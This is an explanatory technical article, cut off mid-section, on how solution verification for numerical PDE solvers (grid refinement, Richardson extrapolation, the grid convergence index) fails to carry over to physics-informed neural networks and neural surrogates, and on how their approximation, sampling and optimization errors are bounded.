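# Optimization error, seed variance and underspecification as replacements for solution verification in learned models

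## What is solution verification, and why can a trained network not use it as it stands?

Solution verification is the practice of estimating how far a computed answer lies from the exact solution of the equations behind it. Computational engineers use it when they predict the air flow over a wing or the current through heart tissue by solving partial differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. Few of these equations have solutions that can be written as a formula, so engineers divide space into small cells and time into short steps, and have a computer solve a large, finite set of algebraic equations instead. This approximation makes the answer slightly wrong even if the program has no mistakes. Engineers usually estimate the error by repeating the calculation on finer and finer grids and checking how the answer converges.

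Researchers now also train neural networks to do some of this work, and a trained network can return a whole temperature or velocity field in milliseconds. The error in its answer depends on the training data, how well the training went and the random numbers drawn at the start of training. None of these is a grid spacing, so an engineer cannot estimate the error in the usual way, by refining the grid.

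### Verification and validation

Verification and validation mean much the same in ordinary English, but engineers distinguish them. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) describes verification as the mathematical question of whether a program solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation as the physical question of whether those are the right equations. Validation compares a model's output with measurements of the real system. Verification needs no measurements, and it comes in two kinds.

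Code verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, usually on problems with known answers. Such problems are scarce, so engineers manufacture them. They pick a smooth function, insert it into the equation, and add whatever is left over as an extra source term. The function then solves the modified equation exactly, and a correct program should reproduce it more closely on each finer grid, at the rate theory predicts for its method. Roy's encyclopedia article *Verification* works through an example of steady heat conduction on grids from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points. The rate approached the theoretical one as the grids became finer, so Roy considers the code verified for the options tested.

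Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular answer, for a given geometry and inputs. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) adds that this estimate makes sense only for a named quantity of interest, such as the average pressure over a region, because the same run can give a good average and a poor local gradient. Code verification is usually done once for each set of program options, but solution verification must be repeated for every simulation that differs much from the earlier ones. Learned models will have trouble meeting this requirement.

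A medical example shows how the three differ. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) computes an electrical impedance of about 93.95 ohms for a metal electrode that touches heart muscle under blood. Code verification means running the program on a case with a known answer. Solution verification means finding out how far the computed figure lies from the exact impedance of the stated model. Validation means checking whether an actual heart would show that impedance, which further computing cannot settle.

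### Estimating error by refining the grid

Of the numerical errors in a simulation the largest is usually the discretization error, the error made by replacing continuous equations with a finite grid or finite time steps. If $h$ is the grid spacing, $f_h$ the computed answer and $f$ the exact one, then for a smooth problem and a fine enough grid

$$f_h \approx f + C\,h^{p}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. With $p = 2$, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Theory supplies a formal order for each numerical method. The observed order is what the computed answers actually show, and because the formula has three unknowns ($f$, $C$ and $p$), three grids are enough to find it. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the answers on the fine, medium and coarse grids, with each spacing $r$ times the next finer one. Then

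$$p = \frac{\ln\left[(f_3 - f_2)/(f_2 - f_1)\right]}{\ln r}.$$

Suppose that the coarse, medium and fine grids give 1.160, 1.040 and 1.010, and that each spacing is half the one before. The answer changes by 0.120 and then by 0.030. The ratio of the changes is 4, which is $2^2$, so the observed order is 2. Richardson extrapolation carries this pattern on to a grid of zero spacing. If every further refinement brings a quarter of the previous change, the changes still to come are 0.0075, then about 0.0019, and so on, and they add up to 0.010. The extrapolated value is therefore 1.000. In general

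$$f \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^{p} - 1}.$$

Few engineers would report the 1.000 as a fact. They keep the computed 1.010 and put a band around it. Patrick Roache proposed a standard form for such bands in 1994, in *A method for uniform reporting of grid refinement studies*. The result, the grid convergence index (GCI), is the estimated error as a fraction of the fine-grid answer, multiplied by a safety factor $F_s$:

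$$\text{GCI} = F_s\,\frac{|(f_1 - f_2)/f_1|}{r^{p} - 1} = 1.25 \times \frac{0.0297}{3} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The band runs from 0.9975 to 1.0225 and contains the extrapolated value.

The safety factor is a convention, usually meant to make the band wider than the true error in 95% of cases (Phillips and Roy, 2014, *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*). Roache uses a factor of 1.25 when three or more grids give an observed order near the formal order, and 3 when there are only two grids. Oberkampf and Roy's stricter rule for second-order methods allows 1.25 only if the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2.

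The NPARC Alliance's tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, on a NASA website, gives the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet as 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79 against a formal order of 2, and the tutorial attributes the shortfall to causes such as grid stretching, shocks and turbulence modelling. With a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI is 0.10%. Under the stricter rule, an observed order of 1.79 narrowly fails, so the safety factor becomes 3 and the GCI rises to 0.25%.

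### What the estimate needs

Everything above depends on the law $C h^p$. The grids have to be fine enough for that one term to dominate the rest of the error, which engineers call being in the asymptotic range. The refinement has to be systematic, by the same factor in every direction and with no loss of grid quality. The other numerical errors also have to be negligible. A solver usually reaches the answer on a given grid by iteration, and Roy asks for the iteration and round-off errors to be about a hundred times smaller than the discretization error. An engineer can usually achieve this by using more computing time. For flow through a packed bed of spheres, Roy estimates that the pressure gradient is within 0.01% of its fully iterated value once the imbalance in the discrete equations has fallen to about a millionth of its initial size.

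The NPARC Alliance tutorial suggests testing whether the grids are in the asymptotic range by computing a second GCI from the two coarser grids and checking that it equals $r^p$ times the first. For the inlet, the ratio of the two sides is 1.002. But if $p$ comes from the same three answers, the algebra cancels and the ratio is simply $f_1/f_2$, here 0.97050 divided by 0.96854. It will be near one whenever the two finest answers are close together, whether or not the grids are in the asymptotic range. The informative test is to compare the observed order with the formal order, which requires that a formal order exist.

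The method has limits even on conventional solvers. Dovelos ran a grid study of the electrode problem with a standard finite-element package and, as a typical user might, did not refine the grid further at the electrode's corners. The answers converged steadily, at an observed order of 1.09. The band with a factor of 1.25 ended 0.0004 ohms short of the true impedance, while a factor of 3 would have covered it. A more serious failure appeared when Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver. Swapping the conductivities of blood and tissue, for instance, moved the impedance to 136.7 ohms. All five faulty programs converged and passed a grid study. A grid study compares a program's answers only with each other, so it can show that they converge but not that they converge to the solution of the intended equations, which code verification has to establish first.

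### Four kinds of learned model

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is the learned model closest to an ordinary solver. The network takes a place and a time as input and returns the value of the solution there. Training adjusts its weights until the output satisfies the differential equation and the boundary and initial conditions at sampled points. Take the Burgers equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, which appears as an example in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026). The wave starts as $-\sin(\pi x)$ on the line from $-1$ to $1$ and stays at zero at both ends. For a candidate solution $u$ the residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation at a point, is

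$$R = u_t + u\,u_x - \nu\,u_{xx},$$

where $u_t$ is the derivative of $u$ in time, $u_x$ and $u_{xx}$ are its first and second derivatives in space, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(t_i, x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[u(z_j) - g(z_j)\right]^2.$$

The first sum is the average squared residual at $N$ points inside the domain. The second is the average squared mismatch with the prescribed starting and end values $g$ at $M$ points $z_j$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that mismatch counts. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so the method needs no grid. It also uses no measurements, so the lecture notes class this plain kind of PINN more with grid-free numerical solvers than with machine learning proper. Solution verification would be more likely to carry over to this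 kind of network than to any other.

A neural surrogate learns from a solver's output and then replaces the solver. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) defines surrogates in general as approximations of the function that maps a system's input parameters to the quantities of interest. One of the surrogates that Dovelos trained is very simple. It learned from 17 solver runs to take the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the tissue's and return the electric fields and the impedance.

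A neural operator is a surrogate whose input is a whole function. For example, it can take any pattern of heating over a metal plate and return the temperature everywhere on the plate. One common design, the DeepONet, takes the input function's values at a fixed set of points, along with a location, and returns the output function's value at that location. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses a DeepONet that predicts a glacier's velocity as an example.

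A learned world model predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action, and is trained on observed transitions. For a robot arm, the input might be the joint angles and a motor command, and the output the joint angles a fraction of a second later. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to networks without any action input, including one that predicts the position, velocity and spin of a ball bouncing inside a box. Those networks are trained on data from a solver. When the data come from a real robot and nobody has written down equations for it, there is no exact solution to verify the network against. Its predictions can only be compared with reality, which is validation.

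All four kinds depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed fixes the network's initial weights. It typically also fixes the points at which a PINN samples its equation and the order of a surrogate's training examples. Changing only the seed produces a different network that gives somewhat different answers. A conventional solver run twice on the same grid returns the same number, apart from round-off.

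### What is missing

Dovelos states that a learned surrogate has no grid to refine, so a grid study does not apply. This is true but slightly incomplete, because a modeller can refine a network in other ways, by adding neurons or training data or by training for longer, and could put three successively better networks into the formulas above.

Jakeman and colleagues explain why solution verification mostly fails for trained networks. For most networks, nobody knows how fast the error should shrink, and there is no standard procedure for refining the network. The error often falls for a while and then levels off. Practitioners also commonly stop at a test-set score without trying to estimate the error.

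The most serious obstacle is the lack of a theoretical convergence rate. A Taylor expansion gives a second-order scheme its formal order, so an engineer who observes an order of 1.1 instead of 2 knows that something is wrong. No comparable theorem predicts how the error of a typical surrogate changes when its width doubles. A modeller can still compute an observed order from three networks of different widths, but has no theoretical order to compare it with.

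Halving the spacing in every direction is a complete instruction for refining a grid. A network has no equally simple rule, because its width, depth, number of training points, length of training and, in a PINN, the weight $\lambda$ can all change, and the best setting of one depends on the others. Each larger network also has to be trained from scratch.

Levelling off is dangerous because it moves the formulas' results in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where the exact solution is 1.000, suppose the third answer is 1.030 instead of 1.010 because the error has hit a floor.

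| | Regular convergence | Error with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | 1.160, 1.040, 1.010 | 1.160, 1.040, 1.030 |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Extrapolated value | 1.000 | 1.029 |
| GCI with a factor of 1.25 | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| True error of the last answer | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The error has nearly tripled, but the band has shrunk by a factor of eleven. Someone running a second-order solver would be suspicious of an order of 3.6. Capping the order at 2 and using the cautious factor of 3, as the stricter rule requires, widens the band to 1.0%, which is still only a third of the true error. A network has no formal order, so its user has nothing to compare the 3.6 with.

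Variation between seeds makes the problem worse. In the regular example the discretization error is 0.010, so Roy's rule of a hundredth allows other errors of about 0.0001. If a network's answer moved by 0.01 from one seed to the next, that change would be 100 times the limit. If the seed had moved the third answer to 1.055, the two changes would have had opposite signs and the formula for the order would have had no solution. These problems arise because a network's error has several parts, from the architecture, the finite sample and the training, whereas a grid study works only when one part dominates.

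Most modellers instead report the average error on test examples held back from training. This is useful, but it is not solution verification, partly because it is an average and the engineer wants to know the error in one answer. The impedance that Dovelos's small surrogate predicts directly was off by 0.02% to 0.9% at six test points inside the range of its training data and by 19% to 140% at six points outside it, and nobody could have predicted the larger errors from the smaller ones.

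The test examples are another problem. According to *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026), the prevailing protocol trains a neural surrogate on the output of one numerical solver and scores it on held-out runs of the same solver. The training data then contain that solver's numerical error as well as the physics, and a network that reproduces both accurately scores better than one that reproduces only the physics. The National Research Council does not count comparisons between codes as verification, partly because the reference code often cannot be verified itself. It does accept independent reference solutions whose own error is controlled. Testing a surrogate against those would measure its error on the tested inputs, but not on new ones.

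Lakshmanan and Chopra tested whether the solver's grid study could stand in for the network's, using simulated gas flows with shocks. They ran the reference solver at its normal step size and at half that size, and checked whether the difference between the two runs identified the cases in which their network erred most. They measured success by the probability that a bad case gets a higher warning score than a good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was about 0.88 at the shortest prediction horizon, but between 0.38 and 0.53 at every longer one. The network failed mainly at the shocks, where an expansion in powers of the step size no longer describes the error. This is one test on one kind of flow, but the result is not surprising, because the solver's discretization error and the network's training error are different quantities and need not be large in the same places.

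Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations, three of which bear on this gap. Number 5 is to verify the code on test problems. This carries over fairly easily from ordinary practice, since a PINN program can be tested on a manufactured solution just as a finite-element program can. Number 6 is to verify the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks. It is the closest of the 16 to solution verification, but it is weaker than a grid study because the measured error belongs to the benchmark, and someone has to argue that it applies to the case at hand. Number 12 is to examine how sensitive the results are to the random seed. Retraining a model several times takes only computing time and produces a number that looks like an error bar. But networks from different seeds can agree closely on a wrong value, much as Dovelos's five faulty solvers each converged on one, so a modeller tempted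 to use this number in a validation budget in place of the grid error could understate the error.

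## What are the parts of a trained network's error, and which of them can theory bound?

A PINN can miss the exact solution because its architecture cannot represent that solution closely, because training checks the equation at only finitely many points, or because training stops at a worse network than the architecture allows. Mathematicians call the resulting errors the approximation, sampling and optimization errors. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (De Ryck and Mishra, 2024) surveys what is known about each. Theorems bound the approximation and sampling errors for many equations, though rarely with constants that an engineer could use. There is very little theory that bounds the optimization error.

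### Deriving the split

Two numbers describe how well a PINN satisfies its equation. The training residual $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the square root of the loss, so it gives the typical size of the residual at the training points. The full residual $\mathcal{E}_G$ is the same quantity with the sums replaced by integrals over the whole domain. A modeller can compute $\mathcal{E}_T$ exactly and $\mathcal{E}_G$ approximately. The error in the solution is a third quantity, $\mathcal{E} = \|u - u_\theta\|$, where $u_\theta$ is the output of the network with weights $\theta$, and computing it would require knowing the exact solution $u$.

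Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that training returned, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights of the best network that the architecture allows, the one with the smallest full residual. Nobody knows $\hat\theta$, but the derivation only needs it to exist. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$\mathcal{E}_G(\theta^*) = \mathcal{E}_G(\hat\theta) + \big[\mathcal{E}_G(\theta^*) - \mathcal{E}_T(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\mathcal{E}_T(\hat\theta) - \mathcal{E}_G(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[\mathcal{E}_T(\theta^*) - \mathcal{E}_T(\hat\theta)\big].$$

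Everything on the right cancels except $\mathcal{E}_G(\theta^*)$, so this is an identity. The first two brackets each compare the full and training residuals of a single network, so neither can exceed the largest such gap among all networks of the architecture. Therefore

$$\mathcal{E}_G(\theta^*) \le \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_G(\hat\theta)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{2\sup_{\theta}\,|\mathcal{E}_T(\theta) - \mathcal{E}_G(\theta)|}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_T(\theta^*) - \mathcal{E}_T(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

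De Ryck and Mishra call the middle term a generalization gap, and the *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* call it an estimation or quadrature error. This term has to cover every network because $\theta^*$ was trained on these same points, and a network fitted to a set of points may well have an unusually small residual there.

So far this concerns only the residual. To reach the solution error, De Ryck and Mishra assume stability, meaning that there are constants $C$ and $\gamma$ with

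$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_G(\theta)^{\gamma}.$$

Without this assumption, the split would give no information about the solution. Whether the assumption holds depends mainly on the equation. It fails for some Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which arise in optimal control, because a function in eight or more dimensions can have an arbitrarily small mean-square residual and still be arbitrarily far from the solution.

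The survey therefore poses four questions about a PINN. Does the architecture contain a network with a small full residual? Does a small full residual imply a small error? Does a small training residual imply a small full residual? Can training bring the training residual close to its minimum? Theorems show that the answer to the first three is yes for the heat equation, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and several others. The survey finds a shortage of principled analysis of the fourth question, about training.

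The split can help diagnose where a network's error comes from, but it needs information that the user of a real network lacks. Suppose that a network has a training residual of 0.020, and that full and training residuals never differ by more than 0.002. The full residual is then at most 0.022, a bound that doesn't require knowing $\hat\theta$. Suppose we also know that the best network has a full residual of 0.005 and a training residual of 0.004. The three terms of the split are then 0.005, 0.004 and 0.016. Their sum, 0.025, is a slightly worse bound than 0.022, but the terms show that most of the error comes from training and that a larger network would be the wrong remedy.

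### Approximation error

The universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can closely approximate any reasonable function. For a PINN, the relevant theorems also control the error in the derivatives, because the residual depends on them. A network can stay close to a function while oscillating around it, which can make its derivatives badly wrong.

De Ryck and Mishra give one for networks with two hidden layers of $N$ neurons and the smooth activation function tanh. If the target $f$ has $s$ bounded derivatives on a $d$-dimensional unit cube, then for every $k < s$ some network $\hat f$ of this kind satisfies

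$$\|f - \hat f\|_{W^{k,\infty}} \le C\,(\ln cN)^k\,N^{-(s-k)/d}.$$

The left side is the largest error in the function or in any of its derivatives up to order $k$. For the heat equation in one space dimension, $d = 2$ because time counts as a dimension, and $k = 2$ because the equation contains second derivatives. If the solution has six bounded derivatives, the bound falls as $N^{-2}$, apart from the logarithm, so doubling the width cuts it to about a quarter. With the same smoothness in ten dimensions, the bound would fall only as $N^{-0.4}$, and reducing it tenfold would take layers more than 300 times as wide.

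The $N^{-2}$ rate cannot supply the formal order that a grid study for networks lacks. The theorem concerns a network that its proof assembles from pieces of polynomials, and training would find that network only by luck. The rate is also only an upper bound on the error, so observing faster convergence would not indicate a mistake. The constants do not depend on $N$, but in the version for the Navier–Stokes equations they depend on the exact velocity and pressure, which the engineer is trying to find.

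Some results avoid the dependence on dimension by restricting the solutions they cover. De Ryck and Mishra quote one, with explicit constants, for functions with a finite Barron norm, a measure of how much high-frequency content a function has. For any such function, there is a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose combined error in values and first derivatives is at most $(6\ln m + 30)/\sqrt{m}$ times the norm. With 10,000 neurons the bound is 0.85 times the norm, and reaching 0.01 times the norm would take about 200 million neurons. Real networks have far smaller errors, so the bound is useless for estimating them.

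Similar theorems exist for neural operators. For reaction–diffusion equations such as the Allen–Cahn equation, a DeepONet can achieve a residual of $\epsilon$ if it samples its input function at roughly $\epsilon^{-3d/(r-2)}$ points, where $d$ is the dimension of the domain and $r$ is the number of derivatives the solutions have. In two dimensions, the number of points grows as $1/\epsilon$ when $r = 8$ but as $1/\epsilon^3$ when $r = 4$, where reducing the residual tenfold takes a thousand times as many points. Again, the theorem guarantees that such a network exists, not that training will find it.

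### Sampling error

The sampling error shrinks as the number of training points grows. De Ryck and Mishra's general theorem covers points drawn independently at random. With $N$ now the number of points and $n$ the number of weights, the average over all possible draws satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_G^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T^2\big] + \sqrt{\frac{2c^2(n+1)}{N}\,\ln\!\big(R\,\mathfrak{L}\sqrt{N}\big)}.$$

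Here $R$ is the largest weight allowed, $c$ is an upper bound on the squared residuals $\mathcal{E}_G^2$ and $\mathcal{E}_T^2$, and $\mathfrak{L}$ bounds how fast they change with the weights. The last term falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A modeller can in principle evaluate it from the size of the trained network, which makes it more practical than the approximation theorems. But for PINNs the known bounds on $c$ often grow exponentially with the number of layers.

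The bound is loose even when $c$ is modest. A network with two inputs, one output and four hidden layers of 50 neurons has 7,851 weights. If it is trained on 10,000 points and $R\,\mathfrak{L}$ is only 1, which is a generous assumption, the last term is about $2.7c$. Since $c$ is already an upper limit on the squared residual, the theorem gives no useful limit here. Reducing the term to $0.01c$ would take about 1.7 billion points.

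Separate error bounds apply when the training points lie on a regular grid, and these depend on the derivatives of the trained network. For the Navier–Stokes equations in three space dimensions, De Ryck and Mishra quote a theorem that combines the approximation, sampling and stability results. Under this theorem, making the guaranteed error ten times smaller takes at least $10^8$ times as many points inside the domain, and the exact solution must have more than 102 derivatives.

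These bounds are so loose because they cover every network of the architecture, but after training a modeller has only one network to assess. The modeller can average its squared residual over random points that were not used in training, which gives an ordinary statistical estimate of $\mathcal{E}_G^2$. The uncertainty of this estimate also falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it does not grow with the number of weights. The sampling error of a given PINN therefore takes little computation to estimate, even though the theorems bound it only loosely. The estimate can still miss a narrow spike in the residual between the sampled points, and ruling that out takes methods that bound the residual everywhere.

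### From the residual to the solution

The stability assumption has a particularly clean form for linear equations. Zeinhofer, Masri and Mardal (2023), in *A Unified Framework for the Error Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write the equation and its boundary conditions together as $Tu = f$, with exact solution $u^*$, and define the full loss as $E(u) = \tfrac12\|Tu - f\|^2$. They require $T$ to be coercive, which means that for some $\alpha > 0$ every function $v$ satisfies

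$$\|Tv\|^2 \ge \alpha\,|||v|||^2.$$

In words, a function cannot be large unless $T$ turns it into something large. The triple bars are a measure of size that may be weaker than the usual one. Since $f = Tu^*$, the full loss of a network equals $\tfrac12\|T(u_\theta - u^*)\|^2$, and coercivity gives

$$|||u_\theta - u^*|||^2 \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\,E(u_\theta) = \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\big(L(\theta) + \eta(\theta)\big),$$

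where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the sampling gap of this one network. The bound holds for any network, however badly trained. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the equation and the domain and not on the network, which is an advantage over earlier results whose constants contain the network's own derivatives. Somebody still has to compute $\alpha$ for the problem at hand.

Coercivity also determines which kind of error the loss controls. For Poisson's equation with the boundary conditions added to the loss as a penalty, as in most PINNs, Zeinhofer and colleagues prove that a small loss limits the error in the values but not in the gradients up to the boundary. For example, a ripple of height $a$ with $n$ waves along the boundary that dies out smoothly inside can satisfy the equation exactly, so only the boundary term, proportional to $a^2$, contributes to the loss. The total squared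 gradient is proportional to $a^2 n$. Going from one wave of height 1 to 10,000 waves of height 0.1 therefore makes the loss a hundred times smaller and the squared gradient a hundred times larger. An engineer who needs heat flux or stress, which are both gradients, should not rely on this loss. Zeinhofer and colleagues recommend building the boundary conditions into the network where possible, which removes the problem.

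### Optimization error

For the finite element method, Céa's lemma guarantees that the computed answer is nearly as good as the best one the mesh allows. Zeinhofer and colleagues prove a version for PINNs, with an extra term for the sampling and optimization errors. The original proof requires the possible answers to form a vector space, in which the sum of two answers is also a possible answer. Networks of a fixed size don't form one, because adding two networks of width 50 generally takes a network of width 100. Training also can't be expected to find the lowest possible loss. Zeinhofer and colleagues call the optimization error difficult to quantify and assume that it is below some $\epsilon$, though they note that some bounds exist for greedy algorithms.

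This was still the usual treatment in 2026. Nguyen, Ta and Bui (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dirichlet Boundary Control*, study problems like choosing the temperature at the ends of a rod so that the inside follows a desired course. They suppose that training returns a network $\hat z$ with

$$L(\hat z) \le \inf_z L(z) + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}^2,$$

where the infimum is the lowest loss that any network of the chosen architecture can reach. Their bound on the total error, up to a constant factor, is

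$$C_{\text{stab}}\big[C_{\text{train}}(\epsilon_{\text{net}} + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{quad}}\big] + C'_{\text{stab}}M_{\text{bc}}.$$

$\epsilon_{\text{net}}$ is the approximation error, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{quad}}$ is the sampling error, and $M_{\text{bc}}$ limits how rough the mismatch in the boundary and final conditions can be. Under the bound, $C_{\text{train}}$, the weight on the optimization error, can grow as the fourth root of the number of points. If it grows that fast, using sixteen times as many points would shrink $\mathcal{E}_{\text{quad}}$ but double $C_{\text{train}}$.

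The paper also constructs an indicator from residuals at fresh points, but states that the full bound containing it cannot be computed. Its experiments are single runs with seed zero on problems with known solutions, and they do not test the theorems' assumptions. On a cubic test problem, the typical error in the temperature was 0.0023 for one PINN formulation and 0.0007 for the other. Knowing the exact solution makes these errors easy to measure but does not determine $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

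$\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is hard to determine because it compares the trained network with the best one, which training failed to find. The loss is not convex, so a run that has stopped improving may still be far from the best network. But the loss cannot be negative, so the gap in loss between the two networks is at most the achieved loss. Bounds that start from the achieved loss, such as the coercivity bound above, therefore need no assumption about training. Bounds proved before training do need one, because the achieved loss is not yet known.

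A polynomial fit has no such difficulty. Its output is a weighted sum $\sum_i \theta_i \phi_i(x)$ of fixed functions, and only the weights are adjustable. If the equation is also linear, or if the fit is to data, the squared loss is quadratic in the weights. Setting its gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations, and any solution has the lowest possible loss. A computer can solve the system directly, so the optimization error is zero apart from rounding. Spectral methods, ordinary finite elements, and networks in which only the last layer is fitted all work this way. Rounding can still matter if the system is sensitive to small errors. With a condition number of $10^6$, about 10 of the 16 digits in double-precision arithmetic remain accurate.

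Solving directly matters as much as the linear form. De Ryck and Mishra consider a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies up to $K$, fitted to Poisson's equation by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most networks. The condition number is at least $K^4$, and the number of steps needed grows in proportion to it. Stopping early leaves an optimization error that a direct solver would have removed.

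### Surrogates trained on a simulator

For a surrogate, the split changes in several ways. Let $u$ be the exact solution for some input, $u_h$ the simulator's answer and $\hat u$ the surrogate's. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|u - \hat u\| \le \|u - u_h\| + \|u_h - \hat u\|.$$

The first term is the simulator's discretization error, which the surrogate inherits. The second splits into approximation, sampling and optimization errors, as before. No stability constant is needed this time, because the loss measures the distance to the simulator's answer directly, not through an equation.

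Suppose the simulator is off by 1% and the surrogate reproduces it to within 0.1%. The surrogate's true error is then between 0.9% and 1.1%. More training data from the same simulator will not reduce the 1% error, because every new run carries the same kind of error. Reducing it requires a new set of runs on a finer grid. An engineer can estimate this inherited error with an ordinary grid study of the simulator. If the simulator's iterations stopped too early, the surrogate inherits that error too. It may vary irregularly from run to run and so act as noise in the training data.

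Checking a PINN's equation at another thousand points takes little computation, but each new example for a surrogate requires a simulator run. Dovelos trained one on 17 examples, and $1/\sqrt{17}$ is about 0.24, so a bound that falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ would have dropped only to about a quarter of its value at $N=1$. Such a bound, like a test-set score, covers only the average error over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

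Training a neural operator on the equation instead of simulator data avoids the error inherited from the simulator. The loss is then a residual again, and the error bound again includes the stability constant.

### Comparison with a conventional solver

| Conventional solver | Closest counterpart in a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Discretization error | Approximation and sampling errors | One grid spacing controls the first; the size of the network and the number of points control the others separately |
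| Iterative error | Optimization error | A solver has a known target, zero imbalance; the lowest loss a network can reach is unknown |
| Rounding error | Rounding error | Usually negligible in both |
| None | Simulator's error, in surrogates | More training does not reduce it |

Refining a grid adds both unknowns and points where the solver enforces the equation. In a PINN, the number of weights and the number of training points are set independently. The network with 7,851 weights could train on 10,000 points or on 500, and with 500 it might satisfy the equation at nearly all of them and still be wrong in between.

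The difference between iterative and optimization error is more serious. The discrete equations on a grid have a solution with no imbalance, so the remaining imbalance shows how far the solver is from converging. A PINN's loss usually cannot reach zero, because the architecture cannot represent the solution exactly. If the loss gets stuck at $10^{-4}$, the network may be the best the architecture allows, or training may have gone badly, and a modeller cannot tell which from the loss alone. Roy's rule that iterative error should be a hundred times smaller than discretization error therefore has no equivalent that a modeller could check.

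Rounding matters only for unusually accurate networks. *Binary Black Hole Puncture Initial Data with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Assumpção, Brevis and colleagues, 2026) reports relative differences from a conventional solver of about $10^{-8}$ on a problem with rotational symmetry and about $10^{-5}$ on a fully three-dimensional one. Single-precision arithmetic resolves only about $10^{-7}$, so it could not have shown the $10^{-8}$ difference. The paper lists the same three sources of error as De Ryck and Mishra, but its accuracy figures for black holes come from the comparison with the conventional solver, not from an error bound.

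The parts of a network's error also interact more than those of a solver's error. Refining a solver's grid reduces the discretization error, and the engineer can run more iterations to keep the iterative error small. Enlarging a network reduces its approximation error, but the bound on its sampling error grows with the square root of the number of weights. Enlarging the network also changes the training problem, so the optimization error may rise or fall.

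## Why is training often the largest source of error in physics-informed networks?

The loss of a PINN is unusually hard to minimize. It contains derivatives of the network's output, which make its curvature thousands of times greater in some directions than in others. Standard training methods move very slowly in the flat directions and often stop well short of the best network the architecture allows. By correcting for the curvature, several groups have recently brought the error on some test problems close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

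### How the equation makes the loss hard to minimize

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Let $u(x) = a\sin x + b\sin 10x$ on the interval from 0 to $2\pi$, and let the equation be $-u'' = f$. Differentiating twice multiplies the second term by 100 and leaves the first the same size. If $a^*$ and $b^*$ are the correct weights, the mean squared residual is

$$L = \tfrac12\left[(a-a^*)^2 + 10{,}000\,(b-b^*)^2\right].$$

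The curvature (second derivative) of this loss is 1 in the direction of $a$ and 10,000 in the direction of $b$. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and a loss with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. Fitting the model to values of $u$ instead would give equal curvature in both directions, so the imbalance comes entirely from the equation.

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error in $a$ by $1-\eta$ and the error in $b$ by $1 - 10{,}000\,\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than 0.0002, the error in $b$ grows at every step. With $\eta = 0.0001$, $b$ is correct after one step, but the error in $a$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall tenfold. The loss can also look small while the smooth part of the solution is still clearly wrong, because an error of 0.01 in $a$ adds no more to the loss than an error of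 0.0001 in $b$.

A separate step size for each weight would solve the problem in this model, but it helps much less in a network, where each weight affects many frequencies and the flat directions are combinations of thousands of weights.

In *Challenges in Training PINNs* (2024), Rathore, Lei and colleagues credit two earlier papers with identifying this ill-conditioning: *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Krishnapriyan and colleagues, 2021) and *An Operator Preconditioning Perspective on Training in Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (De Ryck and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 analysis assumes the network is nearly linear in its weights. Rathore and colleagues prove a similar result without that assumption, for linear equations and for networks that can fit every training point exactly.

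In their theorem, the condition number grows at least as fast as $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of training points and $\alpha$ is a constant above ½ that depends on the equation and the network. Using 100 times as many points therefore raises this lower bound more than tenfold. Adding points reduces the sampling error but can make the network harder to train.

### Measurements on three test problems

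Rathore and colleagues trained PINNs on three problems with known solutions: convection (a sine wave moving at a speed of 40), reaction (a quantity that grows towards 1) and wave (a vibrating string). Their networks had three hidden layers of 50, 100, 200 or 400 neurons. They trained every combination of problem, width and method from five random seeds, with 41,000 iterations per run and 10,000 training points inside the domain.

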